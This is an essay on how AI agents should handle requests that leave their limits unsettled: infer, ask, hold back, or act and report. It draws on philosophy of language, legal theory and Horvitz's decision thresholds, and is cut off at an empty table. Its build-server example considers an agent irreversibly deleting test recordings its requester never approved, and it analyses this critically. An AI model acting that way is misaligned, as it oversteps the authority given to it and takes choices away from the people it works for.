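# When a request does not settle its own limits: asking, holding back, or acting and reporting

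## How a request implies limits, and three ways it can fail to

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The person who sets the task, the requester, normally states a goal but leaves unsaid most of the method and most of the limits on it, such as what the agent may delete or spend and how far it may stray from the job. The agent has to infer those limits from the words of the request and the reason behind it. Sometimes there is no limit to infer, because the requester never formed a view about the method that now matters. Philosophers of law and language argued over such gaps long before AI agents existed.

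These gaps concern limits that depend on what the requester wants. A duty to a third party, such as not reading a stranger's mail, holds whatever the requester thinks.

### Implicature

The jurist Francis Lieber, in his nineteenth-century *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". She doesn't say what the money is for, but he concludes without wondering that it is for the meat. He assumes she wants his help getting something done, and giving him money would make no sense otherwise. Philosophers call this an implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating.

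The same steps produce limits on how the servant does the errand. Lieber counted eight things the housekeeper leaves unsaid. The servant should buy the cuts the household normally uses for soup, at a fair price, from the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, not somewhere needlessly far away. He should bring back the change, do nothing harmful to the meat on the way home, and remember that it is for the family, not him. A servant who walked to the next town and kept the change would have fetched soup meat but still wronged her. Lieber thought that spelling out all eight points wouldn't have made the instruction complete either, because each specification would need further specifications.

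The word "implicature" comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) started from the idea that people in conversation are normally cooperating, so they try to give enough information but not too much, say what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant and be clear. Grice framed these maxims for the exchange of information but thought they should also cover "directing the actions of others", and pointed to parallels in shared work. For example, if you are helping someone mend a car and the job needs four screws, you hand over four, not two or six.

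On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something when three conditions hold:

- The hearer can presume that the speaker is cooperating.
- To square the speaker's words with that presumption, the hearer has to suppose that the speaker believes the unstated thing.
- The speaker thinks that the hearer is able to see this.

Grice added that the hearer must be able to work the implicature out. The hearer may grasp it by intuition, but there must be an argument that could replace the intuition. The argument draws on the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge, and both parties must have all of these and know that they do. This shared knowledge requirement matters for agents because an agent that has just listed the contents of a disk may know things the requester didn't, and she can't have relied on those things when she made her request.

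People leave limits out of their requests because they expect the listener to know them already. For example, a refugee without papers might ask how to treat a burn and never mention the legal status that narrows the options. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of 400 requests for advice based on situations in human rights reports, explains this omission using Grice's maxim about how much information to give.

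Agents often miss requirements that people leave unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios with such requirements. One example is a request to delete old documents to free up space, which they read as excluding active projects and files without backups. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the figure is not a success rate for ordinary use, and stronger models have come out since. Two independent experts also had to agree that each hidden requirement reflected shared expectations and that an agent could discover it. A scenario whose requester had no view either way should have failed that review, so the benchmark measures how often agents miss an implicature, rather than what they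 do when there is none.

One remedy is for requesters to say more. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that agents seldom asked about them. It advises users to state in advance which data an agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer these from the goal. The advice is sensible, but the researchers did not test whether following it helps, and it runs into Lieber's regress. Requesters also can't state limits on things they have never thought about.

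### When the working out does not finish

Grice noticed that several different suppositions might each make sense of a speaker's words as cooperative. In that case, he wrote, the implicature is a disjunction of them (this, or that, or the other), and if the list of possible explanations is open, the implicature is indeterminate. He made this remark at the end of the paper and did not develop it there.

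The philosopher Wayne Davis thinks it undoes the theory. In *Determinacy and calculability* (1998), he argued that cooperation alone constrains a speaker too little to require any particular belief. His entry on implicature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says "I ate some of the cookies." She may mean that she left some, that she isn't sure whether she left any, or, as an understatement, that she ate them all. A cooperative speaker could mean any of these, so we can't tell which she means just by assuming that she is cooperating.

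Davis also objects that Grice's method predicts implications that speakers don't intend. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all do, supposedly because a speaker who believed the stronger claim would have made it. By the same reasoning, it should convey that it is false that several do, since "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, but hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". The derivation looks convincing only to a hearer who already knows what conclusion it should reach.

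In reply, the philosopher Patrick Rysiew proposed asking only what the speaker is likely to believe, not what she has to believe. Davis answers that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence doesn't favour it over the alternatives. Alexander Dinges would redefine calculability so that it depends on when a hearer can infer an implicature, not on how.

Rysiew's version seems to be the one that matters for an agent, because an agent about to act needs a reading that is probably right, not one it can prove. Often such a reading is available. The servant could be wrong about the butcher, but he has good reason for his conclusion. Davis's objection has force when several readings are about equally likely. Even then, it concerns what the hearer can derive, and the speaker may have meant something quite definite.

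### Missing information and indeterminate requests

Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, describes a case, based on a real exchange with a colleague, in which the speaker did mean something definite. Jill asks Finn how he is feeling, and Finn answers that he needs to find Suleiman again. Suppose Jill knows that Suleiman is a man Finn met on holiday, an amusing talker who also cooks, gives massages and makes herbal teas for headaches. She can tell that Finn is hinting at something, but not whether he is bored, hungry, sore or suffering from a headache. Grice's disjunction doesn't help, because Finn knows which it is and is hardly trying to convey that at least one of the four is true. But Jill can ask him, and he will tell her. This is a case of missing information, because the speaker has a settled intention that the hearer doesn't know.

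The American jurist John Chipman Gray described a case that looks similar. In *A Realist Conception of Law*, a client hires an architect to build a house, and the architect builds the staircase a certain way because he always does, because the books recommend it, or because it is less trouble. Gray remarks that the client probably never thinks about whether it could be built differently. The architect therefore has no hidden wish to discover. The client's request is indeterminate about the staircase, meaning that he had no settled intention, stated or unstated, about how to build it. Gray was arguing against the theory that a sovereign commands whatever it allows its judges to do. The client could have forbidden that staircase, but it is a stretch to say that he ordered it.

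A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the requester, if asked, would report a view she already had or have to form one. Finn would report a view, while Gray's client would have to form one, probably after asking what the choices were.

People tend to have a third reaction, impatience, when someone suggests a limit that their request really did imply. English contract law uses this reaction as a test. According to the law firm RPC's *Supreme Court clarifies law on implied terms*, a court may read an unwritten term into a contract if, had a bystander suggested the term, the parties would have silenced him with a testy "oh of course".

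Judges are careful not to confuse this with "they would have said yes if asked". In the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015), a tenant had ended its lease in January after paying rent up to late March, and wanted the difference back. The lease had no clause providing for a refund, and the court refused to supply one. It held that the parties' willingness to agree to a term, had someone proposed it, is necessary but not sufficient. The court considered how reasonable people in the two companies' position would have answered, without relying on proof of what the companies actually intended. An agent, by contrast, is dealing with a particular person whose wishes count, but the same caution applies, because a view that the requester would form on being asked is not one that she already held.

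In practice, it is hard to tell whether a requester is reporting a view she already held or forming one when asked. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, cites experiments in which logically equivalent ways of eliciting a preference produced systematically different answers. A requester may therefore form a view so quickly that it feels to her like remembering one. A prompt answer is weak evidence that she already held the view, and giving the same answer to a differently worded question is probably stronger evidence.

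A requester who says "I don't mind, you choose" is reporting a decision to leave the choice open. That settles the matter, and the agent is free to pick. Lieber listed the wish to leave someone "a choice of means" as one reason people speak loosely, and treated the speaker who isn't clear in his own mind as a separate case.

### The build server

Suppose a developer runs a build server, a machine that turns source code into a finished program and then tests it. The disk is nearly full, so she tells an AI agent to free space so that tonight's release can run. The agent clears some temporary files, but that isn't enough. It then finds a large folder of videos showing the program's screen during test runs. Deleting the folder would free enough space.

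Some limits clearly follow from the request. The agent mustn't delete the source code or anything else the release needs, and presumably it shouldn't delete anything that people on the team still need. It is less clear whether it may delete the recordings. Since they are the biggest thing on the disk, the agent could reason that the developer would have said so if she wanted them kept, or equally that she would have named them if she wanted them gone. Both are arguments from silence of the kind that Davis distrusts, and both assume that she knew the folder was there.

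**Novelty.** Suppose an update to the testing tool switched on recordings last month, and the developer has never heard of them. The general limit, to delete nothing that people still need, doesn't decide the case, because nobody has yet decided whether to use the recordings for anything. A court faced the same problem in a Pennsylvania case of 1873, recounted in an editor's note in Lieber. Two congregations had built a church to share for "divine service", and one of them later started a Sunday school in it. Sunday schools had been unknown in the neighbourhood when the two made their agreement. The court ruled the school out, partly because of how both congregations had acted on the agreement for years. An agent looking at a month-old folder has no such history to guide it.

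**Open texture.** Now suppose the team has a written rule for the server, "delete old build files". Any general term or rule can meet cases that its makers did not foresee and its wording does not settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this famous as "open texture". It is unclear whether the recordings are build files, because the build server produced them in a run that a build set off, but they aren't part of the program. It is also unclear whether a file from last Tuesday is old. Lieber's example was the word "highway" in laws that predate the railways. A North Carolina court later held that a railroad was not a highway under a statute that punished highway robbery with death. Lieber's editor thought that railways were no doubt highways for most other purposes. Knowing what the word meant would not have been enough to predict either answer.

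**Conflicting cues.** Cues in a task's wording, rules or surroundings can also point to opposite limits. Suppose the server has a rule to delete anything older than 90 days, but the recordings are four months old and sit in a folder named "keep". Grice discussed a related kind of clash. A man who is asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be useful, so the hearer infers that he doesn't know the town and won't say more than he has evidence for. The hearer can infer this because one speaker faced both demands. On the server, one person may have written the rule and another named the folder years apart, so there may be no single speaker whose cooperation would explain both. Ranking the cues in advance is also hard. Linguists have tried to rank the principles of conversation, but Stephen Levinson and Yan Huang put them in opposite orders,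 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

None of these variations alone makes the request indeterminate. The developer may have named the folder "keep" for a reason she could readily give, in which case the agent is only missing information. If the person who named it has left the company and she has never opened it, she would have to decide what she wants done with it. The disk may look the same to the agent in both cases.

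It has four possible responses. It can infer the limit anyway, treating the developer's purpose, a release that runs tonight, as enough to decide what happens to the recordings. It can ask her a clarifying question before acting, which is worthwhile if a wrong guess would on average do more harm than the interruption. It can follow a conservative default, a standing rule to take the narrower or less consequential course when a limit is unsettled, and leave the folder alone even if the release then fails. Or it can act and then report, for instance by moving the recordings to other storage and telling her, so that she can reverse the move.

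## Does the requester's purpose always supply an answer?

The case for inferring anyway depends on how much the requester's purpose settles. The developer wants tonight's release to run, and presumably she wants other things too, such as a working product and a team that can track down its own bugs. If those wants together settle what should happen to the recordings, the agent can work out the answer even if she has never thought about them. If they don't, an agent that says it inferred her wishes has made the choice itself. Philosophers have defended both positions, mostly with examples about parks, parties and children's games.

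### Why some requests leave the matter open

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known argument for gaps. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are plainly vehicles, and whoever made the rule had things like them in mind, but then a child arrives with an electric toy car.

Hart thinks anyone who makes rules for the future works under two handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. Nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances, so the rule-maker who banned cars from the park didn't foresee the toy car. Indeterminacy of aim follows from this ignorance. The rule-maker decided that peace in the park was worth giving up driving there, but he didn't decide whether to give up some of that peace so that children could enjoy toy cars, because the question had never come up.

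Hart argues that the rule-maker has not only failed to foresee toy cars but also hasn't ranked peace against every competing interest. When he learns about toy cars, he still has to choose between those interests. By choosing, he makes his original aim more determinate and settles what "vehicle" means for this rule. If Hart is right, a developer who decides that the recordings can be deleted has a more definite aim than she had before. An agent that deleted them an hour before she decided wasn't carrying out that aim, because she didn't have it yet.

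Some answers are still better than others. Whoever applies the rule should ask whether the toy car is similar enough to the plain cases in the respects that matter, and the rule's purpose helps identify those respects. Hart still considers the result "in effect a choice", even though it can be defensible.

A more detailed rule wouldn't help much either. The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but it would then be deciding future cases "in the dark", as Hart puts it, including some it would want to exempt once it saw them. He allows that some conduct is easier to regulate in advance. A rule can forbid killing with only a short list of exceptions, such as self-defence, because so few circumstances change our view of it. The limit on deleting source code is a rule of this kind. Standards like a "fair rate" for an industry to charge are at the other extreme. A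 few rates would be absurdly high or low, but Hart sees no uniquely correct answer among the rest, only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests.

The term "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it in 1945 about words rather than rules. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew gigantic, or one that could be revived after death. Past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether such an animal would be a strange cat or a new species.

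Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because their use already fluctuates. A more precise definition can fix vagueness but not open texture, since nobody knows where the next gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which caused no trouble until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. They point out that in such cases the word's normal use rested on a presupposition that later failed.

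The team's rule, "delete old build files", has both problems. "Old" is vague, and the team could fix it by writing "more than thirty days old". "Build file" has open texture. The term worked while builds left behind only the program and the intermediate files used to make it, but then an update to the testing tool added recordings. The team can now decide whether recordings count as build files or give them a separate name, but it could hardly have done either before the recordings existed.

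An order to one person can likewise leave open what he should do. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a builder who shows his assistant a mark, and the assistant brings the tool that carries it. In section 41, the builder gives the sign for a tool without knowing that it is broken. Wittgenstein says that nothing has been settled about what the assistant should do. He might stand there at a loss, or show the builder the pieces. If they had a convention, for instance that the assistant shakes his head when a tool is broken, the order would still have a use. Without one, an assistant who brings the nearest substitute is neither obeying the order nor disobeying it. He may be helping, but his reason comes from what he knows about building work, not from the sign.

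### When a gap does no harm

Often it doesn't matter that a speaker has left something unsettled. Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, imagines two students getting ready for a party. Chet tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He might mean every beer they bought at the bodega, every beer in the apartment or every beer for their guests, and the bucket might be the one in the backyard or the one filled with ice. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Chet needn't have a particular one in mind, and even if he did, he couldn't reasonably expect Tim to identify it. Tim still understands him and knows where to find a beer.

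The philosopher Jeffrey King calls this "felicitous underspecification". In one of his examples, someone watching a group of surfers tells a friend, "Those guys are good", without having settled whether "those guys" includes Zeke or Sid. Buchanan thinks that such speakers convey a "cloud" of contents, not a single one. He suggests that a content belongs in the cloud only if it fits the words and the speaker thinks a hearer who grasped just that content could see what she was after.

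The opposite of felicitous is catastrophic, meaning that the hearer has no chance of understanding. The philosopher John MacFarlane gives an example of each. A chemist who says "those test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid", without indicating which test tubes, has failed to communicate. If she says that some of the tall ones contain it, her assistant understands well enough, although neither of them has a cutoff for "tall" and the tubes run from 10 to 25 millimetres. Buchanan adds that the cutoff can come to matter as a conversation develops. If the chemist next asks her assistant to lock the tall ones away, he has to decide what to do with the 17-millimetre tube.

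This seems to be what happens on the build server. The developer didn't care which temporary files went first, and the agent could understand "free space" without knowing. The gap stopped being harmless when the agent reached a choice that she would care about and her request didn't settle. So whether a gap does harm depends less on the wording than on what the hearer has to do next. This makes gaps riskier in requests than in statements. Tim can understand Chet without choosing among the candidates, but the agent has to either delete a folder or leave it where it is.

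MacFarlane also explains vagueness as indecision in the speaker's mind. We would call two millimetres of hair on a man's face stubble, and ten millimetres a beard. On his view, we are unsure at five millimetres because we haven't decided how to use the words, not because we are ignorant of a hidden boundary. To model this, MacFarlane borrows the idea of a hyperplan from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A hyperplan is a complete contingency plan that permits or forbids each option open to a person in every conceivable situation. Nobody has one, so MacFarlane represents an ordinary, partly undecided person by the set of all hyperplans she hasn't ruled out, each paired with a way the world might be.

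The model defines an indeterminate request fairly exactly. The developer has ruled out every hyperplan on which the agent deletes the source code. Some of the remaining hyperplans permit the agent to delete the recordings and some forbid it. If they all permitted it, or all forbade it, she would have a settled intention about the recordings, whether or not she had ever put it into words.

Buchanan argues that the model fails as a theory of communication. Even if one set of hyperplans matched a speaker's state of mind perfectly, she couldn't expect her hearer to recover that set rather than one of the countless others that differ from it slightly. But this dispute is about what the speaker communicates to the hearer. Both philosophers accept that the speaker may be undecided, in which case no method of interpretation will uncover a decision.

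Buchanan describes a symptom of this. Someone says that Richard, a colleague playing rugby at a company retreat, is tall. Asked whether he meant tall for an executive, the speaker says "Sure", but he would have said the same to "tall for someone from the corporate office?" His readiness to accept either suggests that neither was exactly what he meant. A developer who would say "yes, that's what I meant" to whichever reading she heard first is probably in the same position.

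What a speaker implies can also be indefinite. In an example of Grice's, a professor writes in a letter of recommendation only that Jones is punctual and has excellent penmanship. The professor is plainly warning the reader off, but he needn't have decided whether he means that Jones is a poor student, isn't bright or shouldn't get a place. Buchanan (2013), in *Conversational implicature, communicative intentions, and content*, takes such cases as evidence against the common assumption that what we implicate is always a definite proposition. If that's right, a request can imply a limit without settling exactly where it lies.

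### The case that purpose decides

Wittgenstein also gave what may be the best example for the other side. In a note printed by section 70, someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order, and the natural answer is no. What the man already thought about children and gambling was enough to exclude dice, so he isn't changing his mind or adding a condition when he objects.

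This defeats the simplest argument for gaps, that someone who never thought about something had no view on it. The man never thought about dice and Gray's client never thought about the staircase, but only the client lacks a view. The difference seems to be that the man's other attitudes all count against dice, while nothing the client wants favours one staircase over another. Buchanan makes a similar point about plans. Someone who intends to smoke may be undecided about when and where, but has already ruled out a cigarette that is poisoned or covered in butter, presumably without ever having thought about butter. So an agent should ask whether the things the developer does want all favour the same answer about the recordings, rather than whether she ever thought about them.

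The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further in a 1958 reply to Hart. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) sets out the exchange. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it ought to be one of Hart's plain cases. But Fuller didn't think it was at all plain that the rule should keep the truck out, and he wasn't even sure that it counted as a vehicle under the rule. He concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what the rule is for.

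Fuller's truck is a good objection to the idea that words alone settle the plain cases, but it is weaker evidence that purpose settles the doubtful ones. Schauer says that Fuller would have largely agreed with Hart that doubtful cases exist, although Fuller thought purpose constrained judges in those cases more tightly than Hart allowed. The example also works smoothly because everyone assumes that the rule is there for peace and quiet. If the council had banned vehicles to keep the lawns clear, a truck on a permanent pedestal would be worse than a car passing through.

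Schauer also points out that by the purpose of a law, Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving, which can be very different from what its drafters had in mind. A court may be content with the reasonable purpose, but an agent can't be when the limit depends on what its requester wants. The goal a sensible developer would have is only evidence of the goal this developer has.

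Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford and leading critic, had the most ambitious theory of this kind. *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises views like his as holding that interpretation, not abstract rules, determines the law, and that interpreting the law means looking for what justifies legal practice. In Dworkin's method, which he called constructive interpretation, a judge first asks which principles fit the existing statutes and decisions, and then which of those that fit well enough shows the law in its best light. Dworkin thought this would nearly always make one answer better than its rivals, even in a hard case. He didn't think disagreement among good judges counted against this, since they can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

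An agent could treat a request the same way. It would gather what the developer has said and done, look for purposes that fit, and act on the one that makes the best sense of the whole. This is better than giving up as soon as the request doesn't address something. However, Dworkin designed the method for law and other shared practices, which he distinguished from conversation, where the interpreter tries to recover what a speaker meant. His judge also has the authority to decide and is supposed to use her own moral judgment. An agent that picks whichever reading puts a request in the best light is partly acting on its own opinion of what is worth wanting. And even if Dworkin is right that there is a best answer about the recordings, the developer may not have intended it, a point he and Hart could both accept.

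A more modest approach is to ask what the requester would have said if she had thought of the case, which is an appeal to her counterfactual intention. It has the advantage of relying on her views instead of a reasonable person's, and people do it all the time. Hart describes a boy who watches his father take off his hat on entering a church. The boy could wonder whether he must use the same hand, do it at the same speed, or put the hat under the seat. He mostly knows what to copy because he knows what sort of thing adults think important on such occasions.

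OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, now gives reasoning about a requester's purpose a large role, with one restriction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't explicitly address the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to such gaps. It warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

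The Spec takes a middle course between the two. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these where appropriate. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. But the model must not treat a forecast of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to Hart's point about the toy car, that even a good prediction of how the rule-maker will choose is not his choice. The passage also applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself.

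This leaves much open as guidance for the developer's agent. Under the Spec, according to Mowshowitz, a model facing an ambiguous instruction should cover every reading if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which include requests whose purpose doesn't settle their limits. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the text is a guide to what the company wants rather than to how its agents behave.

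### Where purpose gives out

What the developer would have said depends on how she would have been asked. She would probably say yes to "May I delete some videos that a testing tool has been piling up since last month?" and no to "May I delete the only record of what went wrong in last month's tests?", though both could accurately describe the same folder. Wording affects people's answers even when they are asked directly. When an agent only imagines asking, it supplies both the question and the answer, and it can easily settle on the wording that gives it permission without noticing that there was another.

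One reply is to ask what the developer would say if she knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. That removes the slanted wording but leaves open how much she should be imagined to know. Suppose that next week a customer will report a fault that is visible in the recordings. A developer who knew that would keep them, but neither the real developer nor the agent knows it. If the imagined developer knows only what the agent knows, her answer will depend on how far the agent happened to look. It's hard to see why either imagined developer would be the right one to consult.

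Courts have had similar doubts. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his park example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Justice Holmes held that it was not, and refused to extend the law on the speculation that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft. He was partly worried about giving fair warning to people who might go to prison, which isn't a concern for a developer and her agent. But his distinction between what Congress might well have agreed to and what it had actually enacted also applies to them.

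Purposes can also conflict, which is a problem even for someone who knows them all. In Hart's example of taking care on the road, stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is little trouble unless the car is taking someone who is bleeding to death to the hospital. He thinks we can't say in advance how much of one interest we would give up for the other, because we don't know what combinations will turn up. A higher purpose can sometimes rank the two, but not always. A park may exist for the public's enjoyment, but quiet and toy cars are both ways of enjoying it, and that purpose doesn't determine how much of each to have. In the same way, a successful product needs both tonight's release and an understanding of last month's failures.

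Still, not every conflict leaves a gap. Most choices aren't finely balanced, and a trivial drawback on one side doesn't make a requester undecided. Hart and the defenders of purpose disagree largely about how many cases are finely balanced, which invented examples can't show.

If purpose nearly always decides, competent readers who know the purpose should mostly agree. Studies of how people and AI models read rules may offer some evidence on this. *Judge AI* (2026) describes a study in which Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards were vehicles under the park rule. GPT's answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses experiments in which a rule's words and purpose conflict. In one, a household has banned shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in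 wearing brand-new shoes. Earlier studies found very high correlations between models' verdicts and people's on such cases, but the scenarios had been online before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen them.

These results make it plausible that an agent can read a rule about as well as a person can, but they don't show that the rule settles every case. Suppose half of a group of people say the toy car is a vehicle, half say it isn't, and a model gives each answer half the time. The model's answers would match the group's exactly, but that wouldn't establish what the rule requires.

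*Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites findings that models' readings of legal language change a great deal with the phrasing of the query. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though they still occasionally give implausible answers when they have to say yes or no. Sensitivity to phrasing may therefore be fading as models improve. But a consistent answer doesn't necessarily mean there was a correct answer to find. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) considers an insurance dispute in which an American judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Asking the model this assumes both that the question has one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it, and better models strengthen only the second assumption.

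*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats differing interpretations as a central obstacle to aligning AI with rules written in ordinary language. Legal systems deal with ambiguity both when they write rules and when they apply them. The paper argues that current methods of aligning models don't deal with it at either stage. It tries two remedies taken from American law: prompts that tell the model which interpretive strategy to use, like the canons that guide judges, and a procedure that repeatedly rewrites a rule to make it less ambiguous. Both showed some promise in making interpretation more consistent.

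Hart held that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't remove it, because they are general rules that need interpreting too. His argument suggests that rewriting a rule can do more, but only by settling something the original left open. The team can do this with its own rule about build files because it is entitled to decide what the rule should be. If a program rewrites the rule until several models agree, their agreement is evidence that the new wording is clear, but not that it is what the team originally meant.

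### The recordings again

Hart's account fits well when the recordings are new and the developer has never heard of them. Because she didn't know they existed, she never had to weigh a release tonight against a record of past failures, and if the agent deletes them, it makes that choice for her. A few more details could settle the choice. If the tool was badly configured and every video is blank, nothing she wants counts in favour of keeping them. She is then like the man who asked for a game, because she would say "of course, delete them" without having to think, and the agent can infer that. If tonight's release is meant to fix a fault that only the recordings show, deleting them would defeat the point of the job.

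Purpose is more helpful when the doubt is about the rule "delete old build files", because somebody wrote that rule for a reason. If the reason was that anyone can make build files again from the source code, the rule doesn't cover the recordings, since nobody can rerun last Tuesday's test exactly as it happened. If the reason was only that the disk kept filling up, it probably does. The agent may be able to find out which reason it was, perhaps from a note left with the rule, and in that case the agent only lacked information. But the writer may have had both reasons and never noticed that they could conflict. The rule is then open in the way that Hart and Waismann describe, and more research into its purpose won't settle whether it covers the recordings.

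Hart's and Buchanan's accounts fit the conflict between the 90-day rule and the folder named "keep" less well, because both start from a single rule-maker or speaker who is undecided, whereas on the server two people may each have known what they wanted. A method like Dworkin's works better here. The agent can look for a reading on which both cues make sense. The obvious one is that someone put the recordings in "keep" to exempt them from the rule, since the label would be pointless if the rule applied to them anyway.

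That is a good reason to leave the folder alone, though it isn't proof. The testing tool may have automatically created and named the folder, in which case the name reflects nobody's wishes and there was no conflict. Or the two people may have wanted opposite things. Making sense of both cues then doesn't help, because the agent needs to know which person the developer would side with, and she may never have had to choose.

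## The case for asking first

The agent could also ask the developer. She could say whether she knew about the recordings, which of two colleagues she would side with, and how much tonight's release matters to her. But a question interrupts her, and she may not be there to answer. So the agent needs a way to tell when it has a good enough reason to ask.

### Information and authority

One reason to ask first is that the answer can reveal a preference. If the developer keeps the recordings because a colleague goes through them every Friday, asking her is probably the quickest way for the agent to find out. Such a question is a way to gather information, much like opening a log file, so it is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does. If the agent found the same explanation in an equally reliable source, such as an email from her, it would no longer need to ask.

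The other reason to ask is that the developer is responsible for the server, so she is entitled to decide. If she has never heard of the recordings, she has no preference to reveal, but someone still has to choose between the release and a record of past failures. Asking lets her make that choice rather than the agent.

This second reason holds even if the agent can predict what she will say. Suppose it has worked with her for a year and guesses right 99 times out of 100. Its guess is excellent evidence of what she would choose, but she still hasn't chosen. Similarly, a man may be certain that his wife would agree to lend their car to the neighbours, and she may still be annoyed that he lent it without asking, even if he was right. OpenAI's Model Spec also relies on this distinction between predicting someone's choice and letting them make it.

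People give work to agents partly to avoid small decisions, so a request hands over some authority along with the job. The argument from authority applies only to the choices people keep for themselves, so Gray's architect need not consult his client about every stair. The developer presumably left it to the agent which temporary files to clear first, but she may not have settled which choices she was keeping either. A rough guide is whether she would mind learning afterwards that the agent had chosen. The agent has to predict this too, but people's views on whether they want to be asked are probably steadier than their views on what to choose.

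The two reasons also call for different questions. If the developer knows about the recordings, "May I delete the test recordings?" is enough. If she doesn't, a "yes" would mean very little, because she would know little about what she was approving. The agent has to tell her what the recordings are, that nobody can make them again, and that the release will fail without the space. A permission prompt with only a delete command and a button contains almost none of this. So asking her to make a decision usually takes more of her time than asking her to report a view.

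### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) works out when a program should interrupt someone with a question. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar without asking.

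Horvitz chose between these by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Call the probability that the user wants the action p. Leaving questions aside, there are four outcomes, because she either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The expected utilities are:

- acting: p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)
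- not acting: p × (value of failing to do something wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of rightly doing nothing)

Plotted against p, the two expected utilities are straight lines that cross at a threshold Horvitz calls p*. The program should act only when p is above it. If b is what the user gains from a wanted action compared with inaction, and h is what she loses from an unwanted one, then p* = h / (h + b). When an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be more than 90% sure before it acts.

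Asking is a third option. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action would, and it only delays an action she does want. In such cases, there are typically two thresholds for the probability that she wants the action. Inaction is best below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the upper one.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action is more disruptive, so the program should act only when there is a higher probability that she wants the action. If she is in a hurry, failing to act does her more harm, so the threshold can be lower. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. This is a practical way to hand over authority, because the user decides in advance how high the probability must be before the program acts without consulting her.

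### The recordings in numbers

The same method works for the build server. Let p be the chance that the developer, on reflection, would approve of deleting the recordings. It is easier here to count losses, measured against what she would have chosen. The numbers are invented:

- If the agent deletes the recordings and she would have refused, the loss is 100, because nobody can get them back.
- If it leaves them alone and she would have approved, the loss is 10, for a missed release.
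- If it asks, the loss is 3 whatever she answers, for the interruption.

The expected loss is therefore 100(1 − p) for deleting, 10p for leaving the folder alone and 3 for asking.

| Chance she approves (p) | Delete | Leave alone | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
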